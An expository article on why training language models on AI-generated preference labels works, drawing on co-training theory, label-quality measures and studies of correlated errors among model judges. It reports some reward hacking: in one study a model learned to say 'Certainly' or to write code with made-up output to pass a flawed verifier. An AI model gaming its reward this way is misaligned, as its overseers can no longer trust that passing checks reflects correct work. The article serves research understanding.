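# When a Model's Own Labels Carry Information About Desired Behavior

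## How a model labels its own training data, and why that is puzzling

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Alignment tuning then turns that predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to its developers' standards. This second phase needs labels, which are judgments about which responses are good, and for some years people supplied most of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better response in each pair, often for tens of thousands of pairs, and training makes the model more likely to give responses like the ones they picked.

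Since 2022, developers have used language models for part of this labeling, which they call AI feedback, or RLAIF. The labeler is the model that produces the labels, together with its prompt, and the learner is the model that trains on them. Sometimes the two are the same network, or the learner is derived from the labeler, yet human evaluators still find that the learner's responses improve.

### One prompt, from two responses to an update

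*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. Suppose the generator, the model in its role of writing responses, answers this request twice so that the answers can be compared. The answers differ because the generator samples its words at random. Answer A might name an app for logging in to the neighbor's network, while answer B explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and advises against it.

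A judge model then compares the two answers. Its prompt contains the conversation, one written principle and the answers as multiple-choice options. Under one of the principles, the judge chooses the less harmful response, guided by what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The pipeline takes the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescales them to add up to one. The two resulting numbers, say 0.1 and 0.9, are the label.

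Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the two steps that turn such labels into a changed model. A reward model, usually a language model with a numerical output, learns to give each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences by

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}.$$

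A label of 0.9 therefore pushes the two scores apart until the gap is about ln 9, or 2.2. (One network has to fit many thousands of comparisons, so no single pair gets exactly the gap it asks for.) The generator then trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where the second term penalizes the updated generator $\pi$ for moving away from the starting one, $\pi_{ref}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and rescales. With $\tau = 1$ and a gap of ln 9, the odds of B against A rise ninefold. A generator that wrote the two equally often would now write B nine times for every A. A judge that split its probability evenly would have changed nothing.

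### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Constitutional AI puts a supervised stage before this loop. A model that people have trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticizes each reply according to a principle, and rewrites it. A pretrained model is then trained on the rewrites and generates the replies to be compared. In the main experiments, the judge is a pretrained model with no assistant training. It produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. People also wrote the 16 principles, the judge's worked examples, and 42,496 of the provoking prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harm. This comparison somewhat favors AI feedback, because the older human labels had rewarded evasive answers and workers in the new test were told to mark them down.

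Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison by using human and AI labels for the same tasks. Their judge was an off-the-shelf model much larger than the learner. Evaluators preferred the learner trained on AI feedback to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue. The figures for human feedback were 73% and 64%, not significantly different from those for AI feedback. In a variant without a reward model, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and its average rating serves as the reward. For helpful dialogue, this judge had the same weights as the learner did before training, and the trained model won 66% of comparisons against that starting point. This result is the hardest to explain, because the training used neither a stronger model nor human preference labels.

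Self-rewarding training repeats the loop of labeling and training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model, M1, wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. Training M1 on 3,964 such pairs produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 pairs that it had labeled itself produced M3. Both rounds used direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 won 55.5% of comparisons against M1 and lost 11.7%. Grading also improved, as agreement with human rankings of response pairs rose from 78.7%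 for M1 to 81.7% for M3. However, average response length more than doubled over the same iterations, and evaluators tend to favor longer answers, so length may explain some of the measured gain.

Laboratories now use these methods to build their main models. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that rules or test cases cannot check. Instead, the model that writes the responses also scores them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles together, with only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models use the company's constitution, a long statement of intended values, to rank possible responses for training later versions. Anthropic still uses human labels too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers.

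### Why the loop looks as if it should fail

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) poses a dilemma. If a model could already tell harmful responses from harmless ones, why did it write the harmful ones? If it could not, its labels should be useless for training.

Information theory seems to make this worse. Write $T$ for the facts about which responses people want, $W$ for the model's weights and $L$ for the labels. The weights depend on $T$ because pretraining text is full of human judgments. The labels depend on $T$ only through the weights. For any chain of this form, $T \to W \to L$, the data processing inequality states that

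$$I(T;L) \le I(T;W),$$

where $I$, mutual information, measures how far one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However long the judge reasons before its verdict, the labels cannot contain more about what people want than the weights do. The judge's prompt does bring in something from outside, but not much. Bai and colleagues themselves remark on how few bits of information their principles involve, and a sentence asking for the less harmful response does not explain which responses are harmful. The weights have to supply that.

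The inequality is correct, but it compares labels with weights, and the aim of training is to change behavior. The responses the generator ordinarily produces, $B$, also come from the weights, so $I(T;B) \le I(T;W)$. Labels and behavior therefore have the same upper bound, which doesn't determine which of them carries more information about $T$. Information about desired behavior can be present in the weights and appear when the model is prompted for a comparison, yet have little influence on what the model writes when a user asks for help. Young answers the dilemma with a linear model of the network's internal representations, in which the information the network holds is decoupled from its behavior.

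Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper skeptical of self-improvement, notes that the inequality limits the flow of information but doesn't prescribe an efficient way to infer anything from it. Computation can make existing information accessible, but adding new information requires observation, intervention or independent verification.

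Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures of information mislead here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of a game, with no human games to learn from. The rules are short, and an unlimited observer could evaluate every position from them, but a real learner still gains a great deal from working out their consequences. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

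AlphaZero is an imperfect precedent for alignment because its training labels were true: the rules of a game determine who won. No short set of rules determines which reply to a distressed user is best, and more computation will not recover a human preference that the weights never encoded. The self-rewarding results are consistent with this limit. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

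### What the labels have to contain

A greengrocer sorts melons by glancing at the skin. When the shop is quiet, she also smells the stem end, which takes longer. For a month she smells every melon, writes down "good" or "bad," and uses the notes to correct how she reads skin color. She never cuts a melon open, and nobody tells her which ones are good. Yet she may well get better at judging melons by sight, because the smell gave her information she wasn't using when she sorted quickly.

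Her sense of smell is the labeler, and her judgment by sight is the learner. Color and smell are two views of the same melon, meaning separate sets of information that could each support a verdict alone. Some melons have begun to ferment inside while the skin is a perfect yellow and the smell is sweet. She accepts these melons by either test, which is a shared error, and a month of notes will only make her more confident about them.

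For the notes to help, they must be better than chance about which melons are good. Suppose she finally cuts open 100 melons and compares:

| Verdict of the nose | Good inside | Bad inside |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 48 | 10 |
| "Bad" | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The true-positive rate is 48/60, or 0.80, and the false-positive rate is 10/40, or 0.25. Youden's index, $J$, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.55. It ranges from −1 to 1. When $J$ is above zero, a good melon is more likely than a bad one to be labeled "good". When it is below zero, a bad melon is more likely to get that label, and at zero the label tells you nothing about the melon. Accuracy can be high even when $J$ is zero. A greengrocer who calls every melon good is right about 60 of the 100 melons in this batch, and would be right about 95 if 95 were good. Her $J$ is zero in both cases because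 both of her rates are 1.

For preference labels, $J$ equals twice the accuracy minus one if the better response comes first in half the pairs. Lee and colleagues' large judge matched human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, which gives a $J$ of 0.56 if those preferences are treated as the truth. (People agree with one another on only about 73–77% of such pairs.) Their smallest judge matched them on 62.7%, a $J$ of about 0.25. Yet the learner trained on the small judge's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. So weak labels can be quite useful, probably because a reward model averages over many comparisons and unsystematic mistakes partly cancel. Label quality still matters, since in a separate test of two learners, the one whose labels matched human preferences better won significantly more often.

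The labels must be better than chance, and they must also contain something the learner does not already act on. In the table, judging by smell gets 22 melons wrong. If judging at a glance gets the same 22 wrong, the two sets of verdicts are identical, and the learner can learn nothing from the notes even though $J$ is still 0.55. We cannot check this second requirement from the labels alone, because it also depends on the learner's behavior. In the wifi example, a generator that already writes the refusal 999 times for every harmful answer gets the same ninefold boost from the judge, but its share of refusals rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%. A generator that refuses six times in ten can gain far more from an identical label, even if both models would judge the pair equally well.

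In co-training, learners with different views of the same examples label data for each other, and a theorem gives conditions under which those labels suffice. When a language model judges its own output, the judge has the generator's weights and reads the same words under a different prompt, and it is not obvious that this amounts to a second view. If pretraining text repeats a misconception often enough, the generator will tend to write it and the judge will tend to reward it. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which trains models on problems they generate themselves, acknowledges that its checks measure self-consistency rather than correctness, so consistent errors still enter the training data.

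Labels can also stop being better than chance partway through training. A reward model learns from responses the generator wrote at the start, but the generator's responses change as training continues. Bai and colleagues found that training for too long made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts. One reply correctly explained that no race is superior to another, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

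## Labels from a second, independent view

In the 1990s, crawlers could collect millions of web pages, but programs that sorted them into categories had to learn from pages people had labeled by hand. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, noticed that a web page is described both by its own text and by the text of links to it from other pages. The words "research interests" on a page suggest that it belongs to a professor, and so do the words "my advisor" in a link to it. Given enough labeled examples, a program should be able to classify the page from either description alone.

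Co-training uses each description, or view, to produce labels for the other. Here $x_1$ is the words on a page and $x_2$ is the words in the links to it. From a small labeled set, the algorithm trains a classifier $h_1$ that uses only $x_1$ and a classifier $h_2$ that uses only $x_2$. Each classifier then picks the few pages it is most confident about from an unlabeled pool. Those pages join the training set with pseudolabels, which are labels that the classifier predicted and that training treats as true. The algorithm retrains both classifiers on the larger set and repeats the process. For example, $h_1$ might confidently label a page as a course page because it contains many words like "homework" and "lecture." If the link to that page reads "CS 302," $h_2$ gains an example of a course number in a link, even if the original labeled set had none.

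Blum and Mitchell tried this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22% of them course home pages. In each of five runs they set aside 263 pages for testing and kept the human labels on just 12 of the others, three course pages and nine other pages. Each classifier added four pages per round, one as a course page and three as something else, so after 30 rounds up to 240 pseudolabels stood beside the 12 human labels. They also combined the two classifiers by multiplying their probabilities. The average error rates on the test pages were:

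| Training | Page text | Link text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A classifier that rejected every page would have an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the error of the page-text classifier but barely helped the link-text classifier, perhaps because links contain so few words. These results come from one dataset and one category, and Blum and Mitchell call for more experiments to explain the pattern.

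### How a weak labeler can train a strong learner

Their theorem assumes that each view is sufficient, meaning that some classifier could label every page correctly from $x_1$ alone, and another could do so from $x_2$ alone. It also assumes that the views are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know a page's true label, knowing one view doesn't help you predict the other. Among course pages, for example, those with "handouts" in the text would have to be no more likely than the rest to have "CS 302" in a link.

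The process starts from what Blum and Mitchell call a weakly useful predictor. This is a rule $h$ on $x_1$ such that, for some $\varepsilon$ that isn't vanishingly small,

$$P(h=1) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P(y=1 \mid h=1) \ge P(y=1) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the true label. The rule has to flag a fair number of examples, and those examples have to be positive more often than average. Suppose "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and 40% of those are course pages, against 22% overall. A rule that flags every page with "handouts" is wrong about most of the pages it flags, but it is still weakly useful.

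Under the two assumptions, such a rule and a supply of unlabeled pages are enough to learn a classifier of any desired accuracy, with no further human labels. The classifier must be of a kind that an algorithm can learn efficiently from randomly corrupted labels.

Let $\tilde y$ be the label from $h$. Let $a$ be its miss rate, the share of positives that it labels negative, and $b$ its false-alarm rate, the share of negatives that it labels positive. A learner that trains on $x_2$ and $\tilde y$ can at best discover how often each kind of $x_2$ comes with a positive label. Splitting that frequency by the true label gives

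$$P(\tilde y=1 \mid x_2) = P(\tilde y=1 \mid y=1, x_2)\,P(y=1 \mid x_2) + P(\tilde y=1 \mid y=0, x_2)\,P(y=0 \mid x_2).$$

The label $\tilde y$ depends only on $x_1$. By conditional independence, $x_2$ makes no difference to it for a given $y$, so the two factors that contain $\tilde y$ are simply $1-a$ and $b$. That leaves

$$P(\tilde y=1 \mid x_2) = b + (1-a-b)\,P(y=1 \mid x_2).$$

This is a straight line with slope $1-a-b$, which is Youden's index $J$. When $a+b$ is below 1, the line rises and examples keep their order, so a page that is more likely to be a course page also gets positive labels more often.

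A weakly useful predictor always meets this condition. If $p$ is the share of pages that are positive, $c$ the share that $h$ flags, and $q$ the share of flagged pages that are positive, then

$$a + b = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)} \le 1 - 4\varepsilon^2,$$

because $c$ and $q-p$ are each at least $\varepsilon$ and $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4. The "handouts" rule has a miss rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08, which add up to 0.90.

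If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, and there are as many course pages as other pages, a quarter of the labels are wrong and the formula becomes $0.2 + 0.5\,P(y=1 \mid x_2)$. Link text is sufficient by assumption, so $P(y=1 \mid x_2)$ is either 1 or 0. Links to course pages therefore have a positive label 70% of the time, and other links 20% of the time. With enough data, a learner that adopts the more common label for each kind of link gets every page right. It is then more accurate than its labeler because the wrong labels are spread evenly, which leaves correct labels in the majority for every kind of link.

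With the "handouts" rule, the two frequencies would be 18% and 8%. Both are below half, so adopting the more common label would reject every page. The frequencies are still in the right order, so a cutoff between them solves the problem. (In their proof, Blum and Mitchell instead flip some labels at random until the two error rates are equal, which here makes both about 47%.) The main drawback of weak labels is that the learner needs many more pages to detect a gap of 10 points than a gap of 50.

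Blum and Mitchell treat the theorem as a reason to doubt its main assumption. If the views were truly independent, only four labelings would fit the unlabeled data: the true one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. Unlabeled pages would then be almost enough to identify the true labeling, and few real problems are that easy.

### The same accuracy with the errors in one place

A labeler can have the same 75% accuracy without its errors being independent. For example, it might correctly label all of 1,000 product reviews, half favorable and half unfavorable, except the ironic ones, which it takes literally. It marks 150 mock complaints ("Terrible book, I missed my stop twice") as unfavorable and 100 pieces of mock praise ("Lovely kettle, if you enjoy mopping") as favorable. The miss rate is still 0.3, the false-alarm rate 0.2, and $J$ 0.5. The learner reads the same text as the labeler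 and is flexible enough to tell ironic reviews from plain ones.

For plain reviews, the frequency of favorable labels matches the truth. For ironic ones every label is wrong, so

$$P(\tilde y=1 \mid x_2) = 1 - P(y=1 \mid x_2),$$

and the line slopes downward. The learner reproduces the labeler exactly, irony included. Ten times as much data would give it a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer.

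| | Scattered errors | Errors on ironic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 75% | 75% |
| Youden's index of the labels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner's agreement with the labels | 75% | 100% |
| Learner's accuracy | 100% | 75% |

Anyone who compared these learners by their agreement with the labels would pick the worse one.

Independence depends on both views, so labels that are bad for one learner can be good for another. Suppose the learner saw only each review's star rating, and the ratings were sincere. Five-star reviews would carry a favorable label 70% of the time and one-star reviews 20% of the time, as with the links, and the learner would recover all 1,000 verdicts from the same labels that misled the learner that read the text. $J$ must be above zero in every part of the data that the learner can tell apart, because a positive average over all the data can still include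 a region where $J$ is −1.

Reinforcement learning offers a test of both kinds of error. The labeler here is a verifier, which decides whether an answer is correct, and the generator trains to write answers that pass. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is truly correct, the expected reward follows the same straight line. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. They derive that the share of wrong answers shrinks if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero, and grows if $J$ is negative. When they corrupted the test results that a small model received for its Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. Their theory also predicts that when $J$ is positive, errors slow training but don't change its final result.

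In practice the tolerance varies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, which leaves a $J$ of only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the theory predicts only a delay. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their number.

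Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on decimal arithmetic, with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly," the model learned to open with it and its accuracy leveled off early. When the word was "python," the model learned to write code followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracies as 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python." Random errors mostly just delayed learning. Verifier errors can harm a generator more than label errors could harm the learner in the review example, which could lose accuracy on at most the ironic quarter of reviews. Training can change what a generator writes until all of its answers are ones the verifier wrongly accepts.

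That doesn't always happen. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, once with the usual few tests per task and once with about a hundred others. Of the programs that earned a reward by passing the usual tests but failed the larger set, 48% had real bugs. Yet the two trained models scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on held-out tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow. The model had already written the same wrong programs before training. They seemed to be genuine attempts at particular tasks, with no shared trick that training could spread. The runs were short and the models small, so longer training could give a different result.

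### What agreement between the views proves

Blum and Mitchell's theorem gives no figure for the error of a particular pair of classifiers. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, supply one, and computing it takes only unlabeled data. Their starting point is the data processing inequality. Under conditional independence, the true label is the only connection between the two views, so

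$$I(h_1; h_2) \le I(h_1; y).$$

If the classifiers agree far more often than they would by chance, each must carry information about the true label, because nothing else could make them agree that often.

A simplified case shows how disagreement limits error. Let the classifiers have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, both below one half and the same for positives and negatives. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which under independence happens at the rate

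$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1) \ge e_1.$$

By symmetry, $d$ is also at least $e_2$. Classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% would disagree on 26% of examples, so an observer with no labels could conclude that neither is wrong more than 26% of the time.

The full theorem covers any number of classes and lets a classifier abstain, which suits co-training because each classifier labels only what it is confident about. Take the examples where $h_2$ answers $i$ and $h_1$ also gives an answer, and let $d_i$ be the share on which $h_1$ answers something else. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, if every $d_i$ is below one half, the error rate of $h_1$ on the corresponding class is at most

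$$\frac{d_i}{1-2d_i}.$$

A disagreement of 5% guarantees an error of at most 5.6%. The guarantee holds for all pairs of classifiers at once, so an algorithm can search for a pair that agrees. The sampling allowance shrinks with more unlabeled data and grows with the number of bits needed to describe the classifiers.

Unlabeled data cannot show which class is which. Two classifiers could agree perfectly with "good" and "bad" swapped, and detecting this takes a few true labels. Shared errors are a more serious problem. If two classifiers both label ironic reviews by their literal meaning, they agree on all 1,000 reviews, and the bound would put their error at zero when it is 25%. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement have the same weakness. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that independence is at best approximately true in practice, and they suggest looking for bounds that allow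 the views to share a small amount of information beyond the label.

### What could serve as two views for a language model

Some language data comes in two views. Blum and Mitchell point to earlier work on words with several meanings, such as "plant." The neighboring words indicate whether it means a factory or a living thing, and so does the rest of the document, since a document tends to stick to one meaning. Pictures with text are another candidate. Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, prove that co-training between text and images converges, but they assume conditional independence. *TRiCo* (2025) makes two views of a single image by using two encoders with different pretraining, and treats the results as approximately independent. Different pretraining may well help, but both encoders receive the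 same pixels, so a blurred photograph is hard for both.

A model that judges its own responses has less independent information than a second view would provide, because the judge and generator share both weights and input. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, the label is a function of the learner's input, and a flexible enough learner can reproduce every labeling mistake. Blum and Mitchell warned that unlabeled examples may not help at all when the two views are identical ($x_1 = x_2$). A written principle in the judge's prompt doesn't supply a second view in their sense either, because its wording provides no information about the particular example.

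Using a different model as the judge is the obvious remedy, and several groups have measured how independent its errors would be. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models assess the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the probability that both accept a false claim is

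$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two models' errors are independent, only the first term remains, so two models that each accept 10% of false claims would jointly accept 1%. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of probe, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. In this example, those correlations would raise the joint rate to 4.2% within a family and 3.3% between families. A judge from another family is somewhat more independent, but most of the excess over 1% remains. In their data, the actual rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, and with another type of probe the small advantage of using a different family reversed.

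Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and on a test of response preferences it was equivalent to 2.0. Blum and Mitchell assume independence given only the true label, so items that are hard for every model are enough to violate their assumption. But Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only about 7% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters.

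*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, so using better models doesn't seem to help. Using a judge of a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialized decision model. A generator and a judge with the same weights presumably share even more errors than these different models do.

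Co-training with language models has nevertheless worked. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) paired a large prompted model with DeBERTa, a much smaller one. In one version, the first view was the set of probabilities GPT-3 gave to possible answers under four prompts, which a small trainable layer corrected and combined. The second view was DeBERTa's internal representation of the same text. In another version, they replaced GPT-3 with T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and trained a short sequence of vectors placed before its input. The two models took turns labeling the examples they were most confident about, starting with half of the data and covering more in later rounds.

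The best result came on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without human labels for the task, T0 rose from 68.9% to 87.0% and DeBERTa reached 86.3%. Training T0's vectors on the full human-labeled set gave 90.6%. With GPT-3, the gain on RTE was much smaller, from 62.8% to 64.9%, though DeBERTa reached 67.4%.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, T0 fell from 56.4% to 49.1%. Lang and colleagues traced the failure to the condition in Blum and Mitchell's proof. The miss and false-alarm rates of the pseudolabels added up to 0.93 after the first round of training and 0.98 after the next, so $J$ was 0.07 and then 0.02. These values were positive, but far too small for the amount of data they had. On CB, a dataset with 250 training examples, DeBERTa's confident labels were 98% accurate after one round. T0 then overfitted to the 112 examples it received,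 and the two models began to make almost identical predictions. T0 still rose from 58.9% to 67.9% overall, but it lost part of an early gain in the later rounds.

Lang and colleagues describe their views as highly dependent, and both models do read the same text. Independence therefore cannot explain their 18-point gain on RTE. The two models did have different pretraining, and the filter's first batch of pseudolabels on RTE was 90% accurate. Later theory replaces independence with expansion, a weaker condition that allows dependent views.

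A more recent method, from *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (Rahman and Caragea, 2025), gives the large model a smaller role. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, labeled all the unlabeled texts once, and two small classifiers then trained on these fixed labels. Each classifier tracked its confidence in every label during training and how much that confidence fluctuated, and used both to decide how much weight the other should give each example. With 20 to 2,000 human labels per dataset, the pair averaged 23.3% error over five datasets, compared with 25.0% for Phi-3, and did better than Phi-3 on four of the five.

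Rahman and Caragea also tested the method with parts removed on three of the datasets. The complete version had an error of 33.0%. The error was 40.8% when the two small classifiers exchanged their own confident labels, as in the 1998 algorithm, without using Phi-3's labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from Phi-3, which had more knowledge than the classifiers. Normally each classifier starts from a different half of the human labels, and giving both the same half raised the error by only 0.5 points. A single classifier with randomly chosen weights did 0.9 points worse than the pair. Since both classifiers read the same text, these smaller gains came from differences in how they were trained.

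## Expansion: what can replace independence

Home pages for laboratory courses tend to have "lab" both in their own text and in the links to them. Each view then helps to predict the other even among course pages, so conditional independence fails. Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that real data typically violate the assumption and proposed a weaker one, weak dependence. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning*, define it as

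$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) \ge \lambda \, P(x_1 \mid y)\, P(x_2 \mid y)$$

for some $\lambda$ above zero, each label $y$ and every pair of values that the views can take. This amounts to saying that a share $\lambda$ of the examples have independent views, while in the others the views can depend on each other in any way. Full independence is the case $\lambda = 1$.

Even a small $\lambda$ helps a great deal if the labeler is right whenever it is confident. Suppose a page-text classifier confidently picks out a few course pages, and a link-text classifier trains on them until it misses only a share $\delta$ of them. If the link-text classifier missed a share $m$ of all course pages, then under weak dependence it would miss at least a share $\lambda m$ of these few, so $m$ is at most $\delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$, it misses at most 5% of all course pages, however few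 were picked out for training.

Weak dependence is not enough for Blum and Mitchell's result about weak labelers, however. Their straight line required the labeler's miss and false-alarm rates to be the same for every kind of link, and weak dependence lets those rates vary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the "handouts" rule could give some seminar links a positive label 91% of the time and some course links only 2% of the time. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the 1998 method fails even when the views are only weakly dependent, unless the first classifier is already good.

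Agreement still limits error. If two classifiers disagree on less than a share $d$ of examples, their error is below $4d/\lambda$, unless they have the labels reversed or give almost every example the same label. Outside those cases, if $\lambda = 0.1$ and the classifiers disagree on less than 0.1% of examples, their error is below 4%. To find such a pair, Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm obtains the true label whenever the classifiers disagree, because at least one of them is wrong.

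None of this covers a model that judges its own text. If both views are the same text, each $x_1$ occurs only with itself as $x_2$, so $\lambda$ is zero.

### Spreading a little in each round

Independence and weak dependence both imply that a tiny set of confident labels can spread to nearly all examples in one round, but Blum and Mitchell needed 30 rounds in practice. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replace both assumptions with one that requires only some progress in each round.

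They consider only confidence that an example is positive. Let $S_1$ be the values of the first view that make its classifier confident, and $S_2$ the same for the second view. On any positive example, both classifiers are confident, exactly one is, or neither is. The positive examples are $\varepsilon$-expanding if, for every possible $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$P(\text{exactly one}) \ge \varepsilon \, \min\big[P(\text{both}),\, P(\text{neither})\big].$$

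One classifier can supply useful labels to the other only on examples where exactly one of them is confident. The inequality ensures there are many such examples until the classifiers have covered nearly all the data.

The theorem starts from confident sets that cover a share $\rho$ of examples. In each round, both classifiers train on all the examples that at least one of them is confident about. With high probability, they reach an error of at most $e$ within a number of rounds proportional to

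$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{e} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\rho}.$$

In the early rounds, the share of examples on which both are confident grows by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon/2$ per round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it doubles about every seven rounds. Once it is above one half, the remaining share halves at least once every $8/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 40 here.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the learners are never confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a class that fills a rectangle. A learner that labels points as positive only if they fall inside the smallest rectangle around its positive training examples will miss some positives at first, but will never label a negative as positive.

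In return, the views can be highly dependent. In one of their examples, $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ with one of its $d$ coordinates, chosen at random, resampled. The views are not weakly dependent, but the data still expand, with $\varepsilon$ on the order of $1/d$.

### One ring or two

Suppose course pages have four kinds of text, A to D, and four kinds of link, 1 to 4, which occur in eight equally common combinations:

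A–1, 1–B, B–2, 2–C, C–3, 3–D, D–4, 4–A.

These form a single ring. Replacing 2–C with 2–A, and 4–A with 4–C, splits it into two rings, one with A and B and the other with C and D. Each kind of text still occurs with two kinds of link.

In both cases, the text classifier starts out confident about A and nothing else. The number of combinations that at least one classifier is confident about then grows as follows:

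| | One ring | Two rings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| After round 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| After round 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| After round 3 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In the single ring, text A occurs with links 1 and 4, so the link classifier learns those. Link 1 also occurs with text B and link 4 with text D, and from those texts the labels reach links 2 and 3. With two rings, A and B occur only with links 1 and 2, so the labels spread no further. Both classifiers are then confident about the same four combinations, and neither is confident about the other four. No combination has exactly one confident classifier, so the inequality fails for every positive $\varepsilon$. In the single ring, it holds with $\varepsilon = 2/3$.

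The first round looks the same in both cases, so early progress doesn't rule out a later stall. More unlabeled pages of the same eight kinds wouldn't help in the second case, but a single human label on a page with text C would.

Something like this may have happened when T0 and DeBERTa labeled data for each other. On CB, their predictions became almost identical, which leaves few examples where exactly one model is confident. On RTE, expansion could explain the 18-point gain, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply because a tenth of the first confident labels were wrong.

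Balcan and colleagues roughly analyze the effect of confident mistakes. Let $C$ be the share of positives that the classifiers confidently label positive, and $F$ the share of negatives that they confidently label positive. If labels spread through both classes at the same rate, $C$ grows in each round by about $\varepsilon C(1-C)$ and $F$ by about $\varepsilon F(1-F)$. A small fraction $\eta$ of each class's growth also spreads to the other class, so $F$ rises above zero even if the first labels were all correct.

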